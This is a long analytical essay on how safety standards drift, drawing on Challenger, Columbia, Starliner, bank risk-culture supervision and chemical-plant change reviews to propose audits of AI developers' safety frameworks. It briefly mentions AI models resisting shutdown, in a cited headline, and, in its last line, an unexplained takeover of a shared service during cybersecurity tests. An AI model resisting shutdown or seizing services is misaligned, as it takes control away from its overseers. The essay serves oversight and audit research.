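The standard moved because engineers judged each new problem against what they had already accepted. In the original design, hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They came to accept some erosion as long as the ring still sealed, and later accepted gas leaking past the first ring because there was a second. In 1985, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second. NASA responded with a formal constraint on launches,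 then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the contractor warned about the cold weather. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that they did not have enough data to persuade the managers. By then the engineers were expected to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although a launch review is supposed to establish that it is safe.

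### How falling foam became a maintenance matter

Seventeen years later, on February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, also killing seven people. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) quotes a design requirement from early in the program: "No debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank". Yet debris had damaged a shuttle on every flight, and foam had come off on most flights.

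| Date | What happened | How NASA classified it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | A 19-by-12-inch piece of foam comes off the tank | An anomaly, which staff must resolve or show to be safe before the next launch; they close it after repairing the shuttle's tiles, without documenting a fix to the foam |
| 1990 | Foam comes off several areas of the tank | "Not a safety-of-flight concern"; managers begin to treat foam as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repairs between flights |
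| January 1992 | Foam damages the tiles | An anomaly, but for the first time the next shuttle flies before staff close it |
| June 1992 | Foam causes the largest area of tile damage so far | One office calls it an "accepted flight risk", another says it is not a safety issue |
| 1993 | Foam comes off on two more flights | "In-family", meaning within past experience |
| October 2002 | Foam dents a booster | Not an anomaly but an "action", a request for a study, due after the next launch |

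NASA held formal reviews throughout. On October 31, 2002, managers discussed the latest foam loss at a flight readiness review. NASA's head of safety questioned the reasoning, and the participants changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". They then signed the certificate for the next flight. The deadline for studying the foam loss slipped until after Columbia's flight. Participants in Columbia's own readiness review did not discuss the foam, and the program's rules did not require them to, because the October foam loss was classified only as an "action".

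An auditor checking whether NASA had held the required reviews and obtained the required signatures would probably have passed it, but one checking the contents would have found serious mistakes. One slide at the October review listed an unchanged design as a reason to fly, although engineers had changed the design of that part of the tank. NASA's safety office put the probability of losing no foam from the same area at 99 percent. It counted one loss in 61 flights and treated the left and right sides of the tank as equally likely to shed foam, which gave one loss in 122 chances, or 0.8 percent. But the right side had never been seen to lose foam, and the calculation left out three earlier losses from the left. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found seven losses, including Columbia's, on the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 percent.

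### Whether the lessons lasted

NASA had another test in June 2024, when it launched two astronauts to the International Space Station in Boeing's new Starliner capsule. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached, and it temporarily lost the ability to maneuver fully. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA later sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

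Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed test flights. NASA's administrator wrote in *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026) that investigations of those flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly". The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the official investigation's finding that NASA accepted the thruster risk "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", which means nobody had shown that the thrusters could withstand the heat they would meet in flight. Some staff felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, as the engineers had before Challenger's launch.

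NASA did not declare the flight a "Type A mishap", its most serious category, until February 2026, even though the flight's cost far exceeded the threshold. According to Isaacman, concern for the program's reputation influenced the original decision. SpaceQ reports that NASA's safety panel found that the failure to declare a mishap left staff unsure who had authority over decisions and who was responsible for the risk.

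One mission does not prove that the reforms after Columbia failed generally. NASA did overcome strong pressure to bring the crew home on Starliner. The decision proved wise, because another thruster failed on the way down and left the capsule one failure away from an accident that would have killed anyone aboard. The reforms may have helped NASA stop in time, but they did not prevent managers from accepting the risk in the first place. Astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

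### What an auditor could look for

The three cases suggest four signs of drift that an auditor could look for before an accident.

| Sign | What the auditor does | Example from spaceflight |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated waivers | Lists every exception to a safety rule and counts how often managers renewed it instead of fixing the problem | The constraint on booster seals that NASA waived six times in a row |
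| Problems downgraded without new evidence | Finds every problem whose severity rating fell and asks what test or analysis justified the change | Foam strikes that went from "anomaly" to "action" |
| Thresholds moved after a result | Compares the date of the result with the date when someone first proposed the new threshold | Seal erosion that engineers judged acceptable after they found it |
| Dissent that left no trace | Interviews people who attended important meetings and looks for their objections in the minutes | Starliner staff who told investigators that dissent felt like "pushing a rock uphill" |

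An auditor can learn more from the share of waivers that renew earlier ones than from the total. A large company will have more waivers and a careful one may record more, so the total means little by itself. If managers granted 40 waivers last year and 30 renewed an earlier one, the company has probably stopped following some of its rules. It should then either fix the underlying problem or change the rule openly and defend the change.

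Dissent is the hardest to audit because the auditor is looking for records that do not exist. The Starliner investigators interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers. An auditor could privately ask a sample of staff which decisions they had opposed, then check how many of those objections reached the decision-makers. An anonymous survey might help choose the sample.

For all four signs, the auditor should compare present practice with both the original commitment and last year's practice. Suppose a developer promises to review serious alerts within 10 hours and extends the limit by 20 percent each year. No single change looks alarming, but after five years the limit is about 25 hours. An auditor who only looks one year back will report five small changes and may never mention the total increase.

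### Is drift only obvious afterwards?

Critics of this approach can point out that investigators know after an accident which waiver mattered, while an auditor beforehand would have to pick it out from hundreds that will never hurt anybody. Isaacman accepts part of this argument, writing that variances "exist across all major aerospace programs" and are not unusual in themselves. Engineers also learn from experience that some early limits are too strict.

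An auditor's tests would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 waivers are dangerous, and that the tests flag eight of those 10 and 10 percent of the harmless ones. The auditor would then flag 107 waivers, 99 of them harmless. If the auditor treated every flag as a violation, the company would soon stop listening, and would be justified in doing so.

An auditor can judge at the time whether a company has good reasons to accept a risk, without predicting which waiver will cause an accident. NASA's managers were reassured by 112 flights on which foam had done no critical damage. The six flights on which foam was known, or later found, to have come off the same part of the tank were more relevant. Even without knowing what would happen to Columbia, the calculation used for AI developers' clean records would have shown that six safe returns could not rule out a risk of about 39 percent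 that any one such foam loss would destroy the shuttle.

A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, in which the company produces the evidence behind its decision. Auditors could also check themselves for hindsight bias by assessing old waivers without knowing which came from projects that went wrong. If their tests flagged waivers from both kinds of project equally often, they would need better tests.

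### How AI safety frameworks have changed

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists the changes and usually the reasons for them, which makes it the easiest of the three to audit from outside.

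| Change | Old commitment | New commitment | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: testing interval | Full assessment after three months of improvements to a trained model, or sooner if computing power grew enough | Six months | October 15, 2024 | The shorter interval favored frequent tests over thorough ones |
| Anthropic: insiders | Security standard excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders | May 14, 2025 | Few employees could steal a model, and theft is not the main route to the harms in question |
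| Anthropic: pausing | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Delay is compulsory only in certain situations that depend on competitors | February 24, 2026 | A company that paused alone could leave less careful developers in front |
| OpenAI: persuasion | Track a model's power to persuade as a catastrophic risk | No longer track it under the framework | April 15, 2025 | It does not meet the framework's definition of severe harm |

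Anthropic doubled its testing interval after failing to meet it. In a review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished its latest evaluations three days late. It also admits that some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.

Anthropic made the change on insiders eight days before it first applied that security standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind later moved the other way when its April 2026 revision extended its security standard for misuse risks to cover insider threats, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The two standards differ in other respects, so DeepMind's revision does not show that Anthropic was wrong.

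The change on pausing was the largest. The original policy, which PC Gamer quotes, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures could not keep up. The current version requires a delay if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also requires a delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but an auditor cannot easily show that a company has broken a promise to consider something.

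OpenAI made a second important change in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, Fortune (2025) reports. The two rules are hard to compare because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while "high" in the new framework describes what a model can do without them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, considers the new version better structured and praises its coverage of internal deployment. It also objects that the framework is a weak commitment because it rarely states how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

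Some revisions added safeguards. Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a risk tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's 2026 revisions added regular risk reports and outside review. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to approve the reviewers.

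### Learning or drift?

The developers argue that they wrote their first frameworks before anyone had much experience managing these risks, so changing them is a sign of learning. Anthropic has called its policy a "living document" from the start. It argues that a fixed list of tests may miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board lends this some support, because it criticized NASA for having no process to update its hazard analyses when something unexpected happened. A developer that never revised its framework would make the same mistake.

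Revision can reflect learning and still leave the public less protected, so auditors need evidence to tell the two apart. A change is more likely to reflect learning if:

- someone proposed it before the company knew that the old rule would be expensive or impossible to meet;
- it rests on a test or analysis that could have come out the other way;
- the company replaced the old protection with one that works at least as well;
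- the company's revisions also tighten rules, including when that delays a product.

The longer testing interval could pass an audit. Anthropic predicted that it would produce better evaluations, and an auditor can check whether later evaluations included the techniques missing in 2024. A three-day delay alone would have been a poor reason to double the interval.

The change on insiders looks more like drift. Anthropic adopted it just before the standard came into use, and defended it with an argument about how attackers would behave that it could have made in 2023. The argument may still be correct. An auditor would want to know who first proposed the change, and whether security staff had already warned that the company could not meet the old version.

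Anthropic announced and defended its change on pausing, so the change differs from the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described, in which managers did not notice how far their standard had moved. But Anthropic's reason for the change concerns competitors, not new evidence that AI is less dangerous, and the company acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment. Starliner is a warning here because NASA also had a respectable strategic goal, to have two companies able to carry astronauts, and its investigators concluded that this goal led managers to accept more risk.

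Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research needs the closest watching, because the company has changed it several times as its models have improved. In February 2026 the company wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. It rewrote the threshold later that month and revised it again in April and July. Under the July version, a model would not cross the threshold if overall AI progress stayed steady, even if that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement. Each revision may be sensible, but many of NASA's decisions about the seals also seemed sensible at the time.

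Auditors could test for slipping standards by applying every earlier version of a threshold to the newest model. If the model crosses the 2024 version but not the 2026 version, the developer should have to explain publicly what it has learned since 2024 that shows the model is safe enough. Developers would need to keep the old tests working. Some early definitions may be too vague to apply, and the auditor should report that too.

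No current rule requires this comparison, and neither will the Illinois audits. Anthropic has promised a roughly annual outside review, but it will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and NASA might well have passed a review like that in October 2002.

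## Can an outsider assess a company's risk culture?

Staff on the Starliner program told investigators how hard it had been to dissent, but only after the flight had gone wrong. An auditor would want to learn this earlier. How hard it is to dissent is part of a company's risk culture, the shared habits and incentives that shape how people notice, report and act on risk.

Bank supervisors have tried to assess risk culture since the 2008 financial crisis, with some success. Researchers have found that banks with powerful risk officers, or with fewer frauds and customer complaints, tend to be safer later on. These findings are averages across many banks, so a supervisor cannot use them to predict from one bank's culture whether it will get into trouble. In 2025 American regulators decided that their examiners focused too much on how banks are run and too little on whether the banks could lose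 a lot of money.

### Watching a board at work

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, began reviewing behavior and culture in 2010. It had concluded from the financial crisis that supervising "figures and facts" was no longer enough, as it explains in *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*. It hired organizational psychologists and, in the program's early years, carried out 52 examinations, covering 20 banks, 16 insurers, 10 pension funds and 6 trust offices, according to VoxEU.

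Scholten (2015), then a supervisor there, described the steps of a review in a presentation. Supervisors read the company's documents, survey its staff, ask for self-assessments and interview people. They also sit in on a meeting, often of the board, where they look at things that minutes seldom capture, such as whether the chair lets others disagree and whether anyone has arranged for a counterargument. Then they write a report, discuss it with the company and return later to see what has changed. A common problem is a tendency toward "consensus and optimism", in which directors come to feel that dissent is unwelcome, according to *De Nederlandsche Bank*, a case study by the FRC, Britain's audit regulator.

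One weakness of observation is that directors may disagree more politely, or more often, when a psychologist is in the room. The reviews also concentrate on boards and senior managers, with less attention to how habits form lower in the organization. Steven Maijoor, the central bank's chair of supervision, told Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that he was "a little bit careful to focus too much on the culture part", because governance affects behavior and is easier to discuss without getting philosophical.

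It is hard to say whether the Dutch reviews make banks safer. The evidence consists mainly of the central bank's own accounts and interviews with supervisors and bankers, and findings about individual companies are confidential. Simply comparing reviewed and unreviewed banks would also mislead, because the reviewed banks were probably in worse shape to begin with. De Nederlandsche Bank's *Moving from reflex to reflection*, which draws on reviews of 19 banks, explains that a concern about behavior usually triggered the review. The central bank could have learned more by reviewing some banks in a random order and comparing those it reviewed early with those still waiting.

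The European Central Bank has relied more on written expectations. Its draft *Guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) told banks that their progress had generally been insufficient and that the ECB would escalate findings they left unaddressed. The expectations cover leadership, open challenge, accountability and pay. A bank can meet many of them only on paper, a weakness that auditors missed at Texas City. By June 2026 the guide was under in-depth review as part of a campaign to shorten the ECB's guidance (Elderson, 2026, *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*).

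### Commonwealth Bank, from evidence to required change

In August 2017, Australia's financial intelligence agency sued Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest lender, for repeatedly breaking anti-money-laundering law. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, then appointed a panel of three to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability. The panel reported the following April in Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018), *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*.

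| Evidence | Finding | Required change |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors gave the bank's money-laundering controls their worst rating in 2013, 2015 and 2016, and serious weaknesses remained | The board and its committees did not challenge managers enough | Stricter oversight of operational, compliance and conduct risks by the board and top executives |
| Senior managers lost little pay when risks were handled badly | Pay did not support accountability | Clearer personal responsibility, with consequences for pay |
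| The compliance department lacked resources and authority | Risk management worked better on paper than in practice | More power and skill for compliance and operational risk staff |

The panel's explanation was that years of high profits had "dulled the senses" of senior management and that complacency ran through the bank "from the top down" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds*, 2018).

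APRA acted on the findings by adding A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement. It also accepted a legally enforceable promise from the bank to fix the problems (APRA, 2018). It released half of the extra capital in 2020 and the rest in 2022. Commonwealth Bank reports that it has carried out all 35 of the panel's recommendations.

"Complacency" would be a poor audit finding by itself, because a bank could keep disputing it. The panel's version was more useful because it pointed to three bad audit reports and the people who had received them. But the panel knew which records to look at because it began with a scandal. An auditor visiting in 2015 would have had to notice that a second bad rating in two years mattered more than the bank's excellent profits. Mirea Raaijmakers, a former Dutch supervisor, told Starling Insights that the countries that had adopted parts of the Dutch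 approach had all gone through some kind of pain, citing Australia as an example.

APRA later began to survey staff at the companies it supervises, starting with general insurers, so that it could compare each company with its peers without waiting for a lawsuit. Surveys are cheap and reach people a board review would miss. But they are easy to misread, because employees may give the answers they think their managers want. Even honest employees may think their company is normal because they have little to compare it with.

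### The risk officer's rank and pay

An outsider can check some structural features of a company's risk culture without asking employees about their attitudes. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The index reflects whether the company has a chief risk officer, whether that officer is a senior executive, how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee is. For an early version of the study, they collected this information by hand for the 74 largest listed bank holding companies.

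Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating and stock market performance, and lower tail risk (the risk of rare, very large losses) during it. In data from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and higher profits the next year, other things being equal. The 2010 version of the study found a similar link with overall risk after allowing for fixed differences between companies, so the result doesn't just reflect some banks always being more cautious than others.

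It is still unclear whether giving the risk officer a higher rank reduces a bank's risk. A chief executive who has decided to take fewer risks may also promote the risk officer. The officer's rank would then help an outsider predict the bank's risk, but a regulator might achieve very little by ordering a reckless bank to promote its risk officer.

The existence of a board risk committee is weak evidence for an auditor, who can learn more from what its members know and do. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large US bank holding companies to have such a committee, although many large banks already had one. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found that setting one up does not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable, because a good one helps a bank take the right amount of risk, which may not be a smaller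 amount.

### Complaints, fraud and late reports

In a Bank of England working paper, *Organisational culture and bank risk*, Suss, Bholat and colleagues (2021) tried to measure the culture of 150 British banks and building societies without questioning employees. They used 20 indicators, including late or inaccurate reports to the regulator, customer complaints, internal fraud, referrals from whistleblowers and the range of ages and genders among senior staff. They scaled each indicator from 0 to 1 and took a simple average.

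They compared the scores with each bank's z-score two years later. The z-score shows how far profits would have to fall to wipe out the bank's equity, relative to how much they normally vary:

z = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

A bank's z-score measures its distance from insolvency: its return on assets plus its equity ratio, divided by the variation in its return. A bank that earns 1 percent on its assets, has equity of 7 percent and sees its return vary by 0.5 percentage points has a z-score of 16. *Quantifying culture and its implications for bank riskiness* (2021), the researchers' summary of their work, reports that an improvement in culture of one standard deviation went with a 25 percent reduction in risk. Banks whose culture was two standard deviations below average had a 50 percent higher risk of failure.

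That is a large effect, but it is estimated from profits and equity, not from a count of banks that failed. If 1 percent of typical banks fail each year, a bank with a very poor culture would have about a 1.5 percent chance of failing that year. A supervisor has good reason to visit that bank sooner, even though it would almost certainly survive the year.

Part of the link may also be circular, because the culture score includes extra capital that supervisors had required of the bank. Supervisors require more capital when they already think a bank is risky. Suss and colleagues used two further statistical methods to test whether risk was influencing culture rather than the reverse, and both supported their conclusion. I would be more confident if the score predicted risk equally well without the supervisors' judgments.

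The evidence for measures of attitude is weaker. *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, an interim report on staff surveys in 113 business units at three large banks, found that units with a favorable risk culture and sound procedures had more desirable risk-related behavior. The report measured behavior inside the units, not losses or failures. *Does Corporate Culture Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila, 2023) used data on individual loans and found that banks whose culture leaned toward aggressive competition approved more loans, accepted weaker borrowers, imposed fewer conditions and later lost more money. Banks that emphasized control and safety did the opposite.

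### Why American regulators pulled back

American bank regulators have moved away from this kind of assessment since 2025. They now want examiners to focus on material financial risk, meaning problems that could seriously damage a bank's capital, loans, earnings or access to cash.

| Change | Effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve principles for examiners | Less attention to processes, procedures and documentation | In use since late 2025 |
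| Federal Reserve ratings of the largest banks | A bank with a serious weakness in one area can more easily count as well managed | Final since November 2025 |
| Rule from two other regulators on formal findings | Examiners generally need a reasonable expectation of material financial harm, or an actual violation of banking law | In force since November 2 |
| Revised CAMELS ratings | Ratings focus on factors that materially affect a bank's finances and risk | Finalized on December 4; each agency still has to adopt them |

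Examiners use the CAMELS system to rate a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A revision proposed in May would have ended the special consideration that management receives in the overall rating, according to Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026). FFIEC (2026), the council that coordinates the regulators, called the final version the first comprehensive revision in 30 years. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) will use the old system until the OCC adopts its own revision.

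The regulators explain their reasons most fully in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (OCC and FDIC, 2026), the rule on formal findings. Examiners and directors have limited time, and time spent on a badly written policy leaves less for a loan portfolio that could cause the bank to fail. Directors also need room to make business decisions, and a bank can appeal more effectively against a finding based on objective facts than against an examiner's general impression of its management.

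Silicon Valley Bank is their main example. It failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had noticed problems, but their findings did not make the bank fix its most dangerous problem in time. A longer list of complaints about governance might not have helped.

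Some commenters on the rule argued that weak policies and procedures give early warning of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC replied that the commenters had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match the agencies' experience.

Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's supervision when Silicon Valley Bank failed, is the most prominent critic. In a 2025 speech, *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, he argued that weak management usually appears as confusion about who is responsible, and as concerns that never reach senior managers, before it appears as a shortage of capital or cash. He cited a 2021 OCC working paper by Gaul and Jones, which found that the management rating is a significant predictor of a bank's later risk and performance. This finding is a good answer to the claim that nobody has shown a link, and the OCC is one of the agencies making that claim.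 But examiners can see a bank's finances when they rate its managers, so the rating does not measure culture alone.

The two sides disagree most about when an examiner may insist on a repair. Under the new American rule, an examiner can still mention a weakness that does not meet the standard, but the bank need not act on it. Commonwealth Bank, for example, paid A$700 million to settle the money-laundering case, less than a tenth of a year's profit, so an examiner might never have classed its weak controls as a material financial risk. The rule would allow a formal finding once the bank had broken the law, but by then the chance to act on the early warning would have passed.

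The regulators reply that their standard for formal findings covers future harm. They argue that an examiner in 2022 could reasonably have foreseen a sharp rise in interest rates and required Silicon Valley Bank to prepare for one. To call a practice unsafe or unsound, which can lead to an enforcement order, regulators must show that serious harm is "likely". Some commenters objected that this requirement would stop them from acting on improbable but very damaging risks. The regulators kept the word and declined to define it with a percentage or a time limit.

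The Federal Reserve has changed how it grades large banks since 2024, and it is too early to see the effect on bank failures. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, a sharp increase from 2024. Because the grading changed, the increase is weak evidence that the banks are better managed.

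### What an AI auditor can borrow

The American regulators can look less at management because a bank's capital and liquidity still give examiners some idea of how much trouble it could survive. AI developers have no equivalent measure of catastrophic risk, so an audit that left out culture would miss more than a bank examination that does the same.

The standard of likely harm would also suit AI developers badly, because even a 1 percent annual chance of a catastrophe would be alarming, yet nobody would call it likely. An auditor should still be as disciplined about evidence as the regulators, and connect every finding about culture to a decision or safeguard that the culture affected. For example, the auditor should go beyond the impression that "staff are afraid to speak up" and give the company a finding it can act on, such as "three engineers wanted to stop this test, and none of them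 told the person who could stop it."

Four indicators from banking seem worth using.

| Indicator | What the auditor checks | What could mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a release | Who has it, who has used it and what happened to them afterwards | A safety chief who never objects may have had no reason to, or no chance of winning |
| Staff surveys | What employees have seen happen, compared with the logs | Loyal employees may describe the company they want to work for |
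| Protected reporting | How quickly managers answer a concern, and whether the people who raise concerns stay and get promoted | A rise in reports may mean more problems or more trust |
| Pay tied to launch dates | Bonus terms, promotion criteria and exceptions | Shares can reward a fast launch even if bonuses do not |

The safety chief's position is the easiest to check, and research on risk officers gives some reason to think it matters. The Illinois audits will already have to cover how a developer empowers its senior staff. An auditor could ask for a list of every release and dangerous test in the past year that someone with safety responsibilities wanted to delay, then find out how each dispute ended. If the safety chief lost all of them, a senior title would be weak evidence of authority.

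The auditor needs to treat employees' reports with more care. Suss and colleagues counted whistleblowing referrals, but penalizing an AI developer for reports would discourage reporting, as would penalizing it for incidents. It is safer to examine a sample of concerns and judge how managers responded. The auditor should also check the logs for serious problems that nobody reported.

### Growth, shares and a sense of mission

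Any measure of culture goes out of date quickly when a company is growing fast. If a developer doubles its workforce in a year, at least half its employees were not there for last year's survey. New employees may have learned their habits at another company, or from a manager who arrived a month before they did. A developer would also release several generations of AI models during the two-year delay in the Bank of England study. An annual survey is probably too infrequent, and a short quarterly survey of a random sample of staff would show changes sooner.

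Shares are a more serious problem because they affect the people who are supposed to object to unsafe launches. Suppose a safety chief earns $500,000 a year and owns $20 million in company shares. If delaying a model would lower the company's value by 5 percent, the delay would cost the safety chief $1 million, or two years' salary. Ellul and Yerramilli reasonably treated a risk officer's high pay as a sign of importance. At an AI developer, the same pay package could raise the safety chief's standing but also create a strong reason to approve a launch. Boards could pay safety leaders mostly in cash, and auditors should report how much of those leaders' wealth depends on the company.

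Shares can also keep former employees quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them. An auditor who had read only OpenAI's policy on raising concerns would have missed this, so exit agreements belong on the list of documents to request.

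A shared sense of mission is harder to allow for. Many people join AI developers because they worry about the technology, and almost all of them would say in a survey that safety matters. Some also believe that their company must stay ahead because its competitors are less careful, so releasing a model quickly can feel to them like the safe choice. Good intentions could make an AI developer's staff complacent, as profits did with Commonwealth Bank's managers, and people may be even less inclined to question good intentions than profits.

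An auditor might detect this by asking employees about facts, but not by asking about their values. For example, the auditor could ask how likely it is that a severe alert sent at night would reach someone within an hour who has the power to stop a test, and then run drills to check. If staff put the chance at 90 percent on average and only four of ten drills succeed, they are too confident in their safeguards, however sincerely they care about safety. The company also learns of a specific problem to fix.

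There are too few AI developers to calculate whether a gap between staff confidence and drill results predicts catastrophes. The Australian survey of business units found that risk culture varied within each bank, and it may vary as much between an AI developer's teams. A company-wide average could therefore hide one careless team with access to the most dangerous model. Auditors should report results by team where they can do so without identifying anyone, and check most thoroughly the teams whose confidence differs most from the drill results.

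## Can audits keep up with monthly changes?

A staff survey goes out of date quickly at a fast-growing AI developer, and an audit of its models and safeguards can do so even faster. The developer may replace a model, give its AI agents new permissions or rewrite a monitor while the auditor is still drafting the report.

A federal safety rule for chemical plants offers a partial answer. Since 1992, it has required plants to review most changes before making them, a practice called management of change. Auditors check every few years whether the plants do this. An auditor at an AI developer could use the same approach, and would need to read only a small sample of changes to find out whether the company often skips the review. It is harder to settle which changes need a review and who decides.

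### What counts as a change at a chemical plant

The rule, 29 CFR 1910.119 (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*), covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and changes to facilities that affect a hazardous process. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the original design specification. For example, a worker can replace a worn valve without a review only if the new valve meets that specification.

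Before making any other change, the company must consider:

- the technical basis for it;
- its effect on safety and health;
- whether operating procedures have to change too;
- how long the change will last;
- who has to authorize it.

The company must also train the affected workers before the process restarts. If the change alters the plant's recorded safety information, the company must carry out a pre-startup review as well. Before hazardous chemicals enter the equipment, reviewers confirm that the equipment matches the design, the procedures are adequate and the change review is complete.

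The company must certify at least every three years that it has audited its compliance with the whole rule. At a plant that changes often, a three-year-old audit reveals little about the current equipment. Under the rule, the reviews are meant to control individual changes, and the audit is meant to check whether the reviews work. According to guidance attached to the rule, checklists suit a stable process but may miss the latest changes in one that is modified often.

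### A temporary pipe at Flixborough

The rule also covers temporary changes, and the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, shows why. The fullest account is the official court of inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975).

On March 27, workers at the Nypro chemical works found a leak in one of six linked reactors, which held hot, pressurized cyclohexane, a liquid similar to gasoline. The next day managers decided to remove the reactor and connect its neighbors with a bypass pipe, which they regarded as routine plumbing. The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before it, so the pipe needed bends. Staff checked that a straight pipe of that width could carry the flow and withstand the pressure. Nobody calculated the forces on the bent pipe or on the flexible joints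 at its ends, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor.

The bypass held for about two months before giving way on June 1. The explosion killed 28 people and damaged more than 1,800 houses. The court examined at length, and rejected, the theory that a fire on a nearby pipe was the trigger, but HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, still mentions the fire as a possible trigger.

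The court found that the workers had cut and welded the bypass accurately, so an inspector who checked only their workmanship would have passed it. The mistake was in the design, and nobody on site had the qualifications and authority to catch it. The works engineer had left early in the year, and the company had not replaced him. The court believed that a qualified engineer would have kept the plant shut until somebody had explained the crack, which might have given staff time to notice the problems with the pipe.

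The crack came from an earlier improvisation. Staff had sprayed treated cooling water on the reactor to dilute small leaks, and nitrates in the water had damaged the steel. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Mundy asks whether even a formal review would have caught this, and suggests that the review might have needed both a chemist and a corrosion expert.

### How change reviews fail

The simplest way to avoid a review is to treat a change as a like-for-like replacement. In July 2005, four months after the Texas City explosion, a pipe at the same refinery burst and started a large fire. CSB traced the failure to maintenance work earlier that year, when a contractor accidentally switched two pipe elbows. They looked the same, but one was carbon steel, which could not withstand the hot hydrogen in its new position.

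Companies also approve changes after making them, as auditors at Texas City reported in 2004. A review that late cannot prevent an accident during the first days of operation, and the reviewers know that an objection would mean shutting down equipment that seems to be working.

Staff may not recognize an improvised response to a problem as a change. CSB's *Management of Change* (2001) describes two accidents in 1998 that followed such responses. At a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a storm cut the power and left a drum partly full of hot, tar-like oil. A supervisor and operators judged from temperature sensors on the outside that the drum had cooled, and opened it about a day and a half after the power failed. Calculations would have shown that it needed weeks to cool. Six people died. At a chemical plant in Baltimore, a supervisor left a one-line instruction to clear a blockage with steam.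 He intended a short burst, but the night shift applied steam continuously and the vessel exploded. CSB recommends training staff to recognize which departures from normal conditions need a review. OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to resume its cybersecurity tests after an unexplained takeover of a shared service was such a departure.

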